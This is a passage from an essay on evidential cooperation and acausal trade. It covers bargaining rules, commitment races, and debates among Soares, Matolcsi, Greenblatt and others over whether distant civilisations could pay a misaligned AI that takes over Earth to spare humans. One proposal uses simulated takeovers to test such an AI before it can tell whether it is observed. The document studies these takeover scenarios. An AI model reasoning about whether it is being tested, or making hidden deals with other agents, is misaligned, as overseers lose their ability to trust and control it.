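In Giles's example, each of the nine other types has a probability of 0.1 and a gain of 2, so the left side is 1.8. The right side is 0.1 × 7, or 0.7, so the compromise is worthwhile. But if humanity believed that more than two ninths of all civilisations shared its values, the same compromise would lose more than it gained by those values. A civilisation with common values has less to gain from trade, and one that expects everyone to share its values has nothing to gain.

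Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can reflect doubts about correlation. If our AI thinks that half the civilisations of some type reason too differently for their choices to be linked to its own, it should count on help from only the other half.

Whether cooperation is worthwhile also depends on the number of players. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to be either of two types, and can produce 2 for each type or 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. Suppose all players' choices match perfectly. With one other player, the expected value of cooperating is 4 and of defecting 4.5. With ten others, cooperating yields 22 and defecting 18, because the player's sacrifice in its own region is now a small part of the total.

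Gains can shrink quickly as civilisations of one type become less confident that the other type exists. The calculations below illustrate one of Treutlein's results with invented numbers, for two types in symmetrical positions that each give the other a share of their resources. Value is the square root of resources in the middle columns. In the last two, it is the logarithm of 1 plus 1,000 times the share, so the first small share is worth far more than later ones.

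| Chance that another civilisation is of the other type | Share given (square root) | Gain over no deal | Share given (logarithm) | Gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 5.9% |

If returns follow a square root, the gain falls roughly with the square of the probability that the other type of civilisation exists. A civilisation that doubts the other type exists wants to give it less, and also expects fewer civilisations to give anything back. The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". If returns are logarithmic, the gain falls more slowly. The value of ECL to a civilisation with unusual neighbours therefore depends heavily on how fast its returns diminish.

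Treutlein also used a theorem to strengthen Oesterheld's case against favouring one's own values. If value is additive and each civilisation's options vary smoothly, two civilisations that maximise different weighted sums could always both do better if each gave up a little of something the other values highly. To avoid missing such gains, all participants have to use the same weights, but the theorem doesn't determine what those weights should be.

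### Why correlation does not fix the terms

Treutlein's example of two players, Alice and Bob, shows how much this leaves open. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her, wherever it is spent. Bob's goal has diminishing returns within each region, so spending *z* units on it in one region is worth √(2*z*) to him. Without a deal, each spends everything on their own goal. With a deal, each could spend a little on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's.

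| Units that each player spends on Bob's goal | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (Alice 0, Bob 5) | 10.0 | 3.16 |
| 1.5 | 12.0 | 3.46 |
| 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.85 |
| 2.25 | 10.5 | 4.24 |

Any deal between 1.25 and 2.5 units leaves both better off than no deal. If their choices are linked, Alice can expect Bob to compromise when she does, but she can't infer from this which compromise he will choose.

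Treutlein proves a general version of this difficulty using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about how everyone's choices go together, under which nobody expects to do better by choosing differently. Suppose Alice believes that Bob will settle on 1.5 units if she does, and will otherwise look after himself. Her best choice is then to settle on 1.5. If she believes the same about 2.25 instead, her best choice is 2.25. Treutlein shows that any definite plan that leaves everyone at least as well off as acting alone can be a dependency equilibrium.

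As a remedy, Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is the outcome with the highest product of the players' gains over no deal, which for Alice and Bob is the row with 1.85 units. It also follows from a few simple requirements. One is that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Another is that the result stays the same if the players are relabelled or the scale of anyone's utility changes. The last is that if some players' payoffs are fixed and the others renegotiate, they reach the same result again. Because the rule is simple, Treutlein hopes that it could be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. He notes that searches for it on Google Scholar return over ten times as many papers as searches for its main rival, but admits that Nash's fame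 may explain this. Human economists' preferences are also weak evidence of what aliens would choose.

A simpler method, putting everyone's utility on a common scale and adding the results, can leave some participants worse off than if they had made no deal. Oesterheld considers setting each participant's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. If a millionaire and a beggar did this, the millionaire would spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and get almost nothing back, so she'd refuse. Scaling by how much each utility function varies has the same problem. In Treutlein's counterexample, one player gets −1 instead of the 0 it would have had with no deal. The Nash solution avoids this because it considers only deals that leave nobody worse off than they would be without one.

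Oesterheld thinks each value system should gain in proportion to the resources it contributes, since those that contribute most would otherwise have little reason to join. Civilisations also differ in their chances of building a friendly AI. If one kind of civilisation succeeds nine times as often as another that is equally common, it will control nine times as many regions and can argue for most of the gains. The other kind can answer that both should settle the terms as if neither knew its chances. This again raises the question of how much of its knowledge an updateless agent should ignore.

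Treutlein shows that the terms also depend on what the players would do without a deal. The natural assumption is that each would act only on its own values, but a player could improve its position by planning to treat the others worse than that if they refused. If bargaining starts from such threats, the Nash solution can leave a player worse off than if nobody had considered cooperating. Treutlein leaves open whether threats matter between civilisations that can't communicate. Explicit threats seem out of place there, but Treutlein thinks they might matter for the same reason that bargaining does.

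Some civilisations may also break away if they could all do better by compromising only among themselves, and Treutlein finds that the Nash solution doesn't always prevent this. With additive value, a stable arrangement always exists if any group that considers leaving expects the rest to respond with the policy that is worst for the group, among those the rest could reasonably follow for themselves. If the group expects the rest to go back to their own best policies instead, there may be no stable arrangement.

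The problem is easier when value is additive. Suppose instead that a civilisation wants someone, somewhere, to prove a famous conjecture, but has no use for a second proof. Even perfectly correlated AIs might then all work on it, or none might. In a puzzle Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, twenty people receive a letter. If exactly five reply, those five win a billion dollars each; otherwise nobody wins anything. If all twenty reason identically, the best they can do is each reply with probability one quarter, which succeeds only about 20% of the time.

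#### Knowledge and early commitments

Oesterheld also gives a puzzle in which the fair terms change when the players learn something. Two agents can each press one button on a distant cake machine, sending either one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other. One values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other the reverse. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. If both flavours are equally likely, each agent can expect an average value of 1.5 when both keep their cakes, 1.8 when both give them away, and 2.2 when every cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour. But once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover has to give up her cake and gets nothing in return, so she would like to renegotiate.

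Oesterheld proposes fixing the weights from a position of ignorance and keeping them. He doubts that civilisations will in practice learn enough about the whole universe to shift the weights much. However, a civilisation could learn something simpler, such as how powerful it is. In another of his puzzles, people stand in a long line, and each can give up $2 so that the next person gets $5. If they don't know their places, all should give. Once they know, the person at the front has nobody to give her money, so she keeps her $2. The second person foresees this and keeps hers too, and so on down the line. A civilisation that knew it was the most powerful of all would be in the same position as the person at the front.

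An agent might also try to get better terms by committing first. Suppose Bob resolves, before thinking about Alice, to compromise only if each of them spends at least 2.4 units on his goal. If Alice works this out, her best reply is to accept, because she gets 10.2 instead of 10. But Alice may already have resolved to spend no more than 1.3, in which case there is no deal. Since the two can't communicate, the outcome depends on which of them fixes a policy before reasoning about the other. This drives the commitment race that Soto describes, and Treutlein cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 work on the problem.

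Bob's plan works only if Alice predicts it and gives way. If he is relying on their similarity, his early commitment is evidence that she has made one too, which is a reason not to commit early.

Treutlein's account makes this less reassuring. He sees no principled line between ECL and acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate each act for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. To estimate what a similar mind will do, our AI has to consider what that mind expects of minds like ours. By the time it has this estimate, it has already made part of its choice. Early commitments could then affect even cooperation that seems to depend only on similarity.

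In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden worries that people might make unwise commitments because they believe they are in a race to commit early, or might learn too much too soon. He suggests that careful research could reduce these risks, and that early AI systems should perhaps avoid the subject until they and we are more competent. This seems sensible, since a bad commitment may be impossible to undo. But waiting has a downside if other civilisations can gain by committing early, and no one has shown that they can't.

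### What would this change today?

Finnveden asks what ECL implies for people who already care about what happens far beyond the regions humans could reach. He thinks future civilisations will be better placed to act on it, because they'll know more about other value systems and will be deciding what to do with large parts of the universe. He would leave this to them for most purposes. He regards all his conclusions as speculative.

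One implication of correlated choices is that people with different visions of the long-term future should fight less over whose vision prevails. Suppose a supporter of faction A can either compete with faction B or work on something both want, such as preventing a catastrophe. On some distant planet, a supporter of B probably faces the same choice about A. If the A supporter works on the shared goal, A loses a little influence here. But that choice is evidence that the B supporter also works on the shared goal, in which case A gains a little influence there.

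Finnveden applies this mainly to people who hope to create very good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. He guesses that his decisions give at least 10% as much evidence about what people with the other group's values will decide as about what people with his own values will decide. On his reasoning, each group should then give the other's values at least 10% of the weight it gives its own.

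ECL might also favour widely shared values. To illustrate, Finnveden supposes that ten times as many civilisations share someone's idea of suffering as share her idea of a good future, but that their choices are only half as strongly linked to hers. Work against suffering then becomes five times as valuable. More civilisations may well agree about what is bad than about what is good.

His largest practical estimate is a guess that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to ensure that AIs built on Earth, even misaligned ones, treat alien civilisations better. The range is wide partly because it depends on how much people care about alien values without ECL.

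ECL also slightly weakens the case for preventing human extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens might settle the space that humans would have taken. Finnveden estimates that aliens would leave empty only about a third of the space that humans could reach first. He also estimates a one-third chance that no other intelligent species would evolve on Earth after us, so on average about a tenth of the space would stay empty. Preventing extinction could therefore become up to ten times less valuable if we went from caring nothing about alien values to caring about them as much as our own. He expects a much smaller effect, because he would be surprised if ECL gave random alien values more than half the weight of ours.

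Riché (2025) considers two hypotheses in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. The first is that we should make decisions as if spacefaring civilisations will claim most of the resources humans could have used, whether or not humans settle space. The second is that a human civilisation would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as the others. If both hold, whether humans settle space matters much less than what they or their AIs do there. Work to prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics would lose much of its long-term importance, though not its importance to people alive now.

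Evidential reasoning about exact copies of ourselves strengthens the first hypothesis. Riché's copies are identical down to the position of every particle, so the argument requires far less correlation than ECL does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilisations are equally likely to be common or rare. If they are common, we have 1,000 copies, and aliens would take 95% of the resources each copy's civilisation left behind. If they are rare, we have ten copies and aliens would take nothing. Someone who considers only her own civilisation expects just over half of its resources to go unused if it dies out. If she also counts what her copies' choices would bring about, the figure is about 6%, because she has 100 times as many copies if civilisations are common.

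Riché left evaluating both hypotheses numerically to later work, and other writers disagree about the facts. Riché quotes MacAskill as writing in 2023 that one could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technological species evolving on Earth if humans died out, and the same chance on aliens settling the star systems humans would have settled. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

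The second hypothesis is harder still to assess. It may be that only a few kinds of species can settle space, which would make their civilisations alike, and humans know too little about either future to be confident that theirs would be better. But humans are unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, and may also be so compared with other spacefaring species. People who care about their own precise values, and expect to build an AI that shares them, would also lose a great deal if aliens took their place. ECL would give them some reason to value what the aliens did with the space, but Finnveden guesses this would make up for less than half of the loss.

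## Would an alien friendly AI rescue us if our own AI project failed?

ECL relies on friendly AIs that each do something for the values of civilisations elsewhere. A civilisation that builds a misaligned AI has no friendly AI to take part on its behalf, and its people are either dead or controlled by an AI with other goals. Some people have nevertheless argued that distant civilisations would offer the misaligned AI something in exchange for leaving survivors, as a form of mutual insurance.

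1. Before a civilisation knows how its AI project will turn out, it has some chance of building a friendly AI and some chance of building a misaligned one that kills everybody.
2. It would gladly give up a tiny part of what it gains from success in return for surviving failure.
3. The friendly AI of a successful civilisation therefore looks for civilisations that failed, and works out which of them would have paid for others if they had succeeded.
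4. It offers to make some of what the misaligned AI wants, in its own region, if that AI leaves its makers alive.
5. The misaligned AI predicts the offer and spares some of its makers, because it gets more of what it wants that way.

The agreement among civilisations resembles counterfactual mugging, since a civilisation gives up resources only if it turns out not to have needed the insurance. The deal with the misaligned AI is reciprocity in Christiano's sense, which means the misaligned AI must be able to predict what the rescuer will do in return. It must also value paperclips in a region it will never see. The maximiser in Yudkowsky's true prisoner's dilemma cares only about its own universe, so a distant rescuer could offer it nothing it values.

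In an online debate about the scheme, James Faville pointed out that present-day humans can't make this trade, because we can't make our decisions depend on what particular aliens would do and we have no means of rescuing anybody. The trading partner is instead the friendly AI that humanity builds if its project succeeds. If the project fails, our side of the bargain is what that AI would have done if it had existed.

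Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who defended the scheme, added that nobody has to work out its details now, as long as humanity would make good choices about it later in the histories where humans keep control.

### What the insurance would pay

Soares, who doubts that the scheme would save us, summarised it with some round figures.

| Step | Share of a civilisation's resources |
|---|---|
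| A successful civilisation sets aside one millionth for rescues | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Only one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, so each has about a thousand failures to cover | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Distance, transaction costs and the misaligned AI's profit use up all but a thousandth of the payment | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 |

A failed civilisation can therefore expect the misaligned AI to spend one trillionth of the resources it controls on the survivors. More generally, if successful civilisations set aside a share *f*, a fraction *q* of civilisations succeed, and costs divide the payment by *k*, each failed civilisation gets

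$$\frac{f\,q}{(1-q)\,k}.$$

Soares has elsewhere estimated that a single star system holds roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach of Earth. By that estimate, one trillionth of those resources is about a trillion star systems, vastly more than the survivors would need.

But the misaligned AI may lose much more than one planet by sparing its makers. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, points out that the quickest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Allowing for aliens who might get to some of that space first, he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI no more than one part in 100 million.

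If these estimates are right, Soares's trillionth would make up for less than two days of delay at Ord's rate, and about an hour at the higher one. To make up for a full year, successful civilisations would have to set aside one part in 5,000 of everything they had at Ord's rate, or one hundredth at the higher rate. The scheme may therefore take a small or quite large share of their resources, depending on how much the misaligned AI loses by waiting.

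Matolcsi thinks the unfriendly AI might not be in much of a hurry. A sensible AI would want to be sure it could control its successors before sending them across the universe, and it could build its factories on Mars while it worked out how. He also thinks humanity could quite easily find one part in ten million of its resources for such payments, which is ten times his upper figure for a year's delay. If eight billion people shared the reachable universe equally, 80 of them would own enough to cover that upper figure, one part in 100 million.

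### Rewarding AIs inside simulations

In his own version of the scheme, a successful civilisation simulates many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations are so convincing that a newly built AI, just clever enough to take over its world, can't tell whether that world is real. If necessary, the civilisation could set aside physical planets and let life evolve on them.

When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the civilisation watches how it behaves. The AI passes the test if it prevents anyone from building a rival, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the civilisation gives it ten real planets to use as it likes, so long as it doesn't torture anyone.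 If it fails, it gets at most a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI in the real world can't tell whether it is in the test. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible and assigns probability *σ* to being in a simulation. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets in the simulated case and loses one in the real case, so it should spare Earth when 10*σ* > 1 − *σ*, which means *σ* > 1/11. In one of Matolcsi's examples, half of all civilisations succeed, and each successful one runs two simulations in which a misaligned AI takes over. Two thirds of the AIs that take over a world are then simulated, and sparing Earth gains an AI more than six planets on average.

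According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, this is another way to describe acausal trade. Humans give up ten planets in universes they control, in exchange for a misaligned AI giving up one in universes it controls. Despite the title, the trade doesn't require tricking the AI into acting against its interests. It is possible because many people would give up ten planets in a universe they control for one inhabited Earth in a universe they don't. Someone who values every planet equally would find this a bad deal, and Matolcsi accepts that total utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, may not want to take part.

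Soares thinks that only the payment would influence the AI's choice, not the simulations. An AI that wants paperclips in the real universe doesn't care how many copies of it exist in simulations. It will respond the same way to a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each as to one simulation with a reward of ten million planets. Greenblatt agrees that for such an AI, it would be enough to predict accurately whether it would spare its makers. Matolcsi accepts this too, but he wants to keep the simulations in case the first AI to take over has a less sophisticated decision theory. Even a causal reasoner has a motive to behave well if it might be in a simulation that tests it, as in Christiano's handover to a simulated civilisation.

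Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, objected that a misaligned AI could use the same strategy. Once it had won, it could run far more simulations than humans would, and in them reward young AIs for ignoring human wishes. Matolcsi replied that the simulations take few resources compared with the reward. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't give up ten planets to gain one, whereas humans would give up ten for Earth. His reply seems right for an AI that decides by how many planets it can expect to gain. An AI that decided only by the number of simulations would be easy for anyone to exploit, so humans couldn't rely on being the ones to exploit it.

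All the resources for this insurance come from civilisations that build friendly AIs. Oliver Habryka therefore described such trades as a multiplier on humanity's success. They make success more valuable, because each success can also save people elsewhere, but they don't make it less necessary.

### Would the other civilisations fail too?

Soares thinks there is a decent chance that failures are very strongly correlated across the whole pool of civilisations insuring one another. Aligning a superintelligence may be a task that a much more competent civilisation could manage but that Earth is nowhere near managing. If so, nearly all the aliens who seem about as capable as we are will fail too, so insuring one another will do them little good.

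An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be manageable, so that half of all civilisations succeed, or so hard that only one in 10¹⁸ does. Before it knows which is true, each civilisation has about a 25% chance of success. With Soares's other figures, a failed civilisation gets a billionth of the resources from the insurance in the manageable case, but only a thousandth of a star system in the hard case. A civilisation that has failed is twice as likely to be in the hard case as in the manageable one.

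Greenblatt answered with a less extreme estimate. He considered all the civilisations that look about as competent as ours, and started from what he took to be Soares's view, that the chance of an AI takeover is about 85%. He thought that even in the worst tenth of the cases where our own AI takes over, more than one in a thousand of these civilisations would keep control, and their resources should easily be enough to rescue the rest. He himself guessed that the chance of takeover is about 35%, and that about 30% of similar civilisations would escape it even in the worst tenth of cases.

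Neither side has evidence about other civilisations, and they disagree about how much outcomes vary between them. If accidents of personality and politics often decide whether a civilisation builds friendly AI, some civilisations like ours will succeed even if ours fails, but if the difficulty of the technical problem decides it, almost none will.

### Would competent civilisations insure doomed ones?

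Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who asks to join a cancer insurance pool. Smoking stands for incompetence at handling dangerous technology, and the tumour for the coming disaster. Others may give the smoker money out of charity, but they won't insure him. The smoker might argue that they would have wanted to insure him before any of them knew who had a tumour, but they can reply that they have never smoked.

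Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined the pool at the age of ten. He imagined a selfish society in which each person has a one-in-ten chance of becoming extremely rich. If ten-year-olds could agree to give up a millionth of any future fortune, they could secure excellent health care for everyone who stayed poor, and most would accept. Civilisations could be in the same position. Each might now put its chance of takeover at 50%, but be able to learn by thinking harder that the chance is close to either 0% or 100%. They would all do better to agree before doing that thinking. Greenblatt regards this as counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi instead of a coin.

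Soares doesn't think a civilisation can treat its own competence like a distant digit of pi, which it can easily leave out of its reasoning. Its competence affects how well it reasons about everything, including whether the insurance is a good deal. If an offer holds only for civilisations that decide without using their competence, competent ones would be right to suspect that someone was trying to cheat them. They could also find better uses for their insurance budget. For example, a civilisation that feared a small group of rebels might launch an AI too early could work out what that particular AI would want and make a deal with it directly.

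Faville's answer depends on who makes the trade. Biological people's competence may be linked to how they reason, but a superintelligent friendly AI doesn't reason badly just because its makers were careless. It could consider the physical history of a civilisation up to roughly the present day, while leaving out some of the logical facts needed to predict how that civilisation's AI project would end. It would then be uncertain about the outcome, much as someone is uncertain about a digit of pi they haven't calculated.

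This answers the objection that the friendly AI would have to make itself stupid. But the AI still needs a reason to leave those facts out, and whether it has one depends on how far an agent should refuse to update.

### What does 2⁻⁷⁵ measure?

We might hope to be rescued by other humans rather than aliens. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the universe keeps splitting into branches, and humanity may build a friendly AI in some of them. People in those branches would share our history, and perhaps some would even remember being us. They would have an obvious motive to save us, but their ability to do so would depend on their branches' measure, which is the weight of those branches in quantum physics.

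Soares warns that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today, because we may just not know whether success or failure is already settled. If failure is settled, humanity fails in almost every branch. Suppose that humanity would succeed only if 75 separate quantum events, each with even odds, all went differently. The successful branches would then have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total measure, or about one part in 40 billion trillion. If a paperclip maximiser valued matter in proportion to the measure of its branch, humanity's successful branches could give it everything they had and still struggle to get one star in return.

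The figure 2⁻⁷⁵ is roughly the point at which the survivors can no longer spare a star, not Soares's estimate of humanity's chances. He asks how far back in history one has to go before 75 lucky events would be enough to avoid the disaster. Branches that split off shortly before the disaster contain people who care about us in particular, but nearly all those people die too. There may be more successes among branches that split off much earlier, but the survivors there have an enormous number of other failed branches to rescue.

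Matolcsi thought the world was far too unpredictable over a period of years for the figure to be so low. A war could halt computer chip production, or a government could allow genetic experiments that led to more capable people. He also argued that the figure conflicted with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Whether a particular person is conceived depends on tiny chance events. If quantum events over the last 50 years could change the chance of success by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then Soares's birth could not have changed it by more than that either, and he would have done more good by buying mosquito nets.

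In Greenblatt's example, Soares's life's work lowers the chance of takeover by only one in ten billion, and a single quantum event 35 years ago could have determined whether someone like him was born. That event could then have changed the chance of takeover by trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

Soares agreed that quantum events could change a whole population over several decades, and that 75 of them might well have been enough 50 years ago. He still guessed that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 starting now, though he had not thought about it in detail. He had meant the figure to be obviously too generous only for people already watching the AI's factories close in on them.

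Greenblatt's argument averages over worlds where work on alignment can succeed and worlds where it can't, so it doesn't give the measure of the survivors in a world where the problem was far too hard. He partly acknowledged this limit. Even a much higher figure might not help. If one branch in ten billion succeeded, its people could give away everything and still cover only half a year of delay at Ord's rate.

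#### The chance before and after

Faville thinks 2⁻⁷⁵ is the wrong number. It gives the measure of our friendly AI after someone has worked out how Earth's project was bound to end. An updateless trader would use the chance our friendly AI seemed to have before that calculation. If the chance of failure is 85%, our friendly AI has a 15% chance of controlling everything in our part of the multiverse, and a trader would discount its promises accordingly.

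At Matolcsi's rate of ten planets for one, whether a misaligned AI benefits from sparing Earth depends on the probability that humanity succeeds. At 15%, the AI expects to gain 1.5 planets from the histories where humanity succeeds and lose 0.85 of a planet from those where humanity fails. At 2⁻⁷⁵, it expects to gain practically nothing and lose almost exactly one planet.

Faville admits that someone buying insurance might not want to trade with an AI that may not exist, because insurance is meant to prevent a bad result and a nonexistent AI couldn't keep its promise when the buyer needed it. He therefore expects our friendly AI's partners to be aliens or misaligned AIs that simply want more resources. They would accept a risky promise if it was generous enough, and they would have far more offers to choose from if they considered AIs that might not exist.

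This changes who would have the resources to rescue us, but it doesn't increase the total amount of matter. If Earth's project never had a real chance, a misaligned AI that spared us would have given up a planet and received nothing in any actual branch. It would spare us only if it kept to a bargain that had looked good from a position of ignorance about Earth's chances. Faville was unsure how strongly AIs built on Earth would tend towards updateless reasoning.

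He guessed that if humanity had no easier way of surviving a misaligned AI, it would have about a 30% chance of surviving to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance trade. He gave 15% to survival through something like ECL, and 10% to other schemes that look similar but differ in important ways. He didn't derive these guesses from a model.

### Could other buyers offer more?

A misaligned AI has no reason to accept the first offer it predicts because, as Soares points out, other AIs might want something from it too. For example, an AI in another branch that wanted staples might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips in exchange for one planet of staples. The human offer would have to beat every competing offer of this kind.

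Matolcsi expects few others to compete with humans for Earth in particular. Humans already have something there that they want to protect, so they will give up more for it than for an ordinary planet. An AI that values every planet equally has no reason to give up more than one planet for it. Some deals would not compete with the humans' deal at all, such as an agreement to make objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews.

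Faville adds that a profitable deal leaves the misaligned AI with more resources for other deals. He allows for exceptions. A better offer might require everything the AI owned at once, or finding partners like our friendly AI might take more resources than the trade was worth. The AI might also dislike what we asked for, or our friendly AI might attach so many conditions to the resources it offered that they lost most of their value.

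### How would rescuers find the right civilisation?

A distant rescuer has to work out that humans lived on Earth, that an AI destroyed them and what that AI wanted. Misaligned AIs might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or countless other things. Soares argues that the share of the offered resources that goes to the right AI shrinks exponentially with the rescuer's remaining uncertainty. If ten yes-or-no questions are open, with even odds on each, that share is about a thousandth. With 75 open questions, it is again 2⁻⁷⁵.

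Matolcsi replied that wrong guesses about which kind of AI to reward cancel out. Suppose there are a thousand equally common kinds of misaligned AI, and each successful civilisation picks one kind at random and devotes resources to what that kind wants. Only one successful civilisation in a thousand makes paperclips, but paperclip maximisers also control only one failed world in a thousand. Each kind of AI gives up planets in its own worlds and is rewarded by its own share of the successful civilisations, so the terms are the same as if there were only one kind.

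This works only if the civilisations and AIs that the rescuers imagine occur in reality as often as they are imagined. Soares thought it would be very hard to imagine the right ones. He compared the problem to gas that has spread through a box after being squeezed into one corner. Inventing a plausible arrangement of the particles is easy, but finding one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is vastly harder. Similarly, a rescuer could easily invent a plausible doomed planet, but nearly all the planets it invented would have no counterpart anywhere, and whatever it offered on their behalf would save nobody.

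Matolcsi tried to show that rescuers didn't need an exact match. He imagined a universe with only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. God tells them that one is in a simulation, and that it will get ten real planets if it gives up a simulated one. The real AI gets nothing for giving up a planet. Although the AIs are different, neither can tell whether it is the simulated one, so both should give up a planet. Soares objected that this result depends on God's assurance that there are only two AIs. Without that, an AI would have to consider the huge number of AIs that someone might have simulated, and it would be very confident that it was real unless the simulators had run an enormous number of them.

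Matolcsi and Soares could not settle this in public, so Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet, to be decided by judges. While they were agreeing on the terms, Soares changed his mind on part of the question. He now thought the simulators could watch a real alien species in their own region until it was about to build a misaligned AI, then use that AI for their test instead of inventing one. It would be as real as any other, so the rescuers' uncertainty would no longer be a problem.

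He later qualified this, but still thought it hard to fool a superintelligence with an artificial world. The concession therefore mattered mainly where real aliens lived nearby, and he thought rescuers in that case had a simpler option than a test. Matolcsi continued to favour simulations as well, because they would give an AI some reason to expect a reward even if it found no friendly aliens within reach.

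### Would the survivors get what they wanted?

Aliens might trade for the wrong thing. Soares worries, for example, that they would secure freedom and a budget of wishes for each human in a way that many people wouldn't survive.

Matolcsi replies that he wants the misaligned AI only to leave people alone on Earth, with the chance to have children and improve things for themselves, rather than to create an ideal world. The AI would have to predict what would earn a reward, which he thinks is no harder a kind of task than what it did in training. In his published list of offers, he would give the AI ten planets if it left everyone alone, fewer if it killed people while taking over, and two if some human population survived in freedom. He would also give two if the AI killed everyone's body but kept their minds running in a virtual world, provided the copies had experiences like those of the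 originals.

This is a good reply if the rescuers are our own descendants or people in a nearby branch. Aliens would have different criteria for a successful rescue. A species that didn't mind losing its bodies might consider the virtual world a complete success and give the misaligned AI the full ten planets for it. The AI would then have no reason to leave us on Earth, which would take more resources.

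### Rescue from compassion

Rescuers could also help simply because they cared what happened to us. Soares expects more help from a coalition of kind civilisations, perhaps including humans in other branches, than from insurance. Greenblatt agrees that kindness is more likely than trade to save humans, though he thinks insurance has a reasonable chance of mattering if kind civilisations don't offer enough help.

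Soares also suggests a rescue that needs no acausal trade. A misaligned AI could scan human brains before it killed us and store the data in case somebody wanted to buy it. As it spread through space, it might meet aliens at the edge of its territory. The aliens could trade paperclips, or resources for making them, for the stored minds and let the restored people live in a corner of their own region. Humans who had built a friendly AI might do the same for other species, giving perhaps a star for each. If enough civilisations predictably bought such minds, misaligned AIs would have a reason to keep them.

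| | Distant insurance | Distant compassion | Sale to nearby aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the rescuer pays | The victims would have paid for others | It cares about the victims | It cares about them, or has some other use for them |
| What the misaligned AI must do | Predict a payment it will never see | Predict a payment it will never see | Store the minds and wait for a buyer |
| Who can be rescued | Civilisations that would have paid | Anyone the rescuer cares about | Anyone whose mind the AI has stored |
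| What the AI gives up | Up to a planet and some time | Up to a planet and some time | A little storage space |

Selling to nearby aliens requires much less of everyone. The AI can see what it is getting, the buyers don't have to search the multiverse for the right civilisation, and the AI doesn't lose any time by leaving people on Earth. Even a causal reasoner would accept the trade. But it requires aliens within reach, and they may never arrive.

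Compassion also extends to civilisations that insurance leaves out, including those that would have let others die. But rescue competes with everything else a kind civilisation could do with its resources. Soares notes that creating flourishing lives takes the fewest resources where a friendly AI is already in charge. A compassionate rescuer would give resources to a misaligned AI in exchange for sparing us only if it thought that saving existing people was worth more than using the same resources to create new ones elsewhere.

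Buyers may also be unkind. Soares expects that plenty of aliens would want human minds for reasons of their own, and that the results could be very strange. He still thinks it fair to say that an AI kills us all if it stores us for sale. He compares this to urging people to wear seat belts without adding that death might turn out to be impossible. Matolcsi and Greenblatt object to telling people that everyone will almost certainly die without mentioning the better arguments that an AI might spare some of them.

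Soares and Matolcsi also disagree about whether our own choices help save us. Matolcsi thinks that if we would give up resources to save others, this is evidence that other civilisations would too, so our decision is partly what saves us. Soares compares this to a child who sees a firefighter rescue a woman from a burning house and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child and the firefighter may reason somewhat alike, but the child deserves hardly any credit. Matolcsi's view is plausible if the rescuers are people whose history split from ours a few years ago. Soares's comparison seems more apt for a far more capable alien civilisation, and in that case what we would have done matters only if the rescuers check it.

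### Should anyone promise to take part?

Matolcsi at first wanted to commit himself to giving away a few planets if our AI project succeeded, so that his present self would have a say in the decision. Today he fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up the planets to prevent that seems obviously worthwhile. A million years after a success, with his friends safe, he might decide that he had better uses for the planets.

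Wei Dai doubted that anyone today could make a commitment that would bind a person so far in the future. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever became rich, which he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replied that a rich man might well keep a childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million of his fortune on toys. Dai thought that even that small a share would matter more to people in the far future than it does to a rich man now, because they might value each additional planet almost as much as the last.

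On Soares's account of logical decision theory, the ancestors' promise isn't needed. A civilisation that gives up resources to rescue another does so because it compares whole policies across all the branches and prefers the one in which everyone survives. Greenblatt also thinks commitments matter only under rather narrow assumptions.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, advised against promising to carry out the scheme. He considers acausal trade potentially very dangerous and sees no need for strong commitments to it. He would commit only to thinking carefully about the argument once humanity has safely made it through the arrival of superintelligence, and to acting on it if it still seems good. Matolcsi accepted that nobody should promise specific actions before people understand the risk of blackmail, and reduced his own promise to remembering, when the time comes, how frightening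 the present was.

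## Does the same reasoning restrain a misaligned AI?

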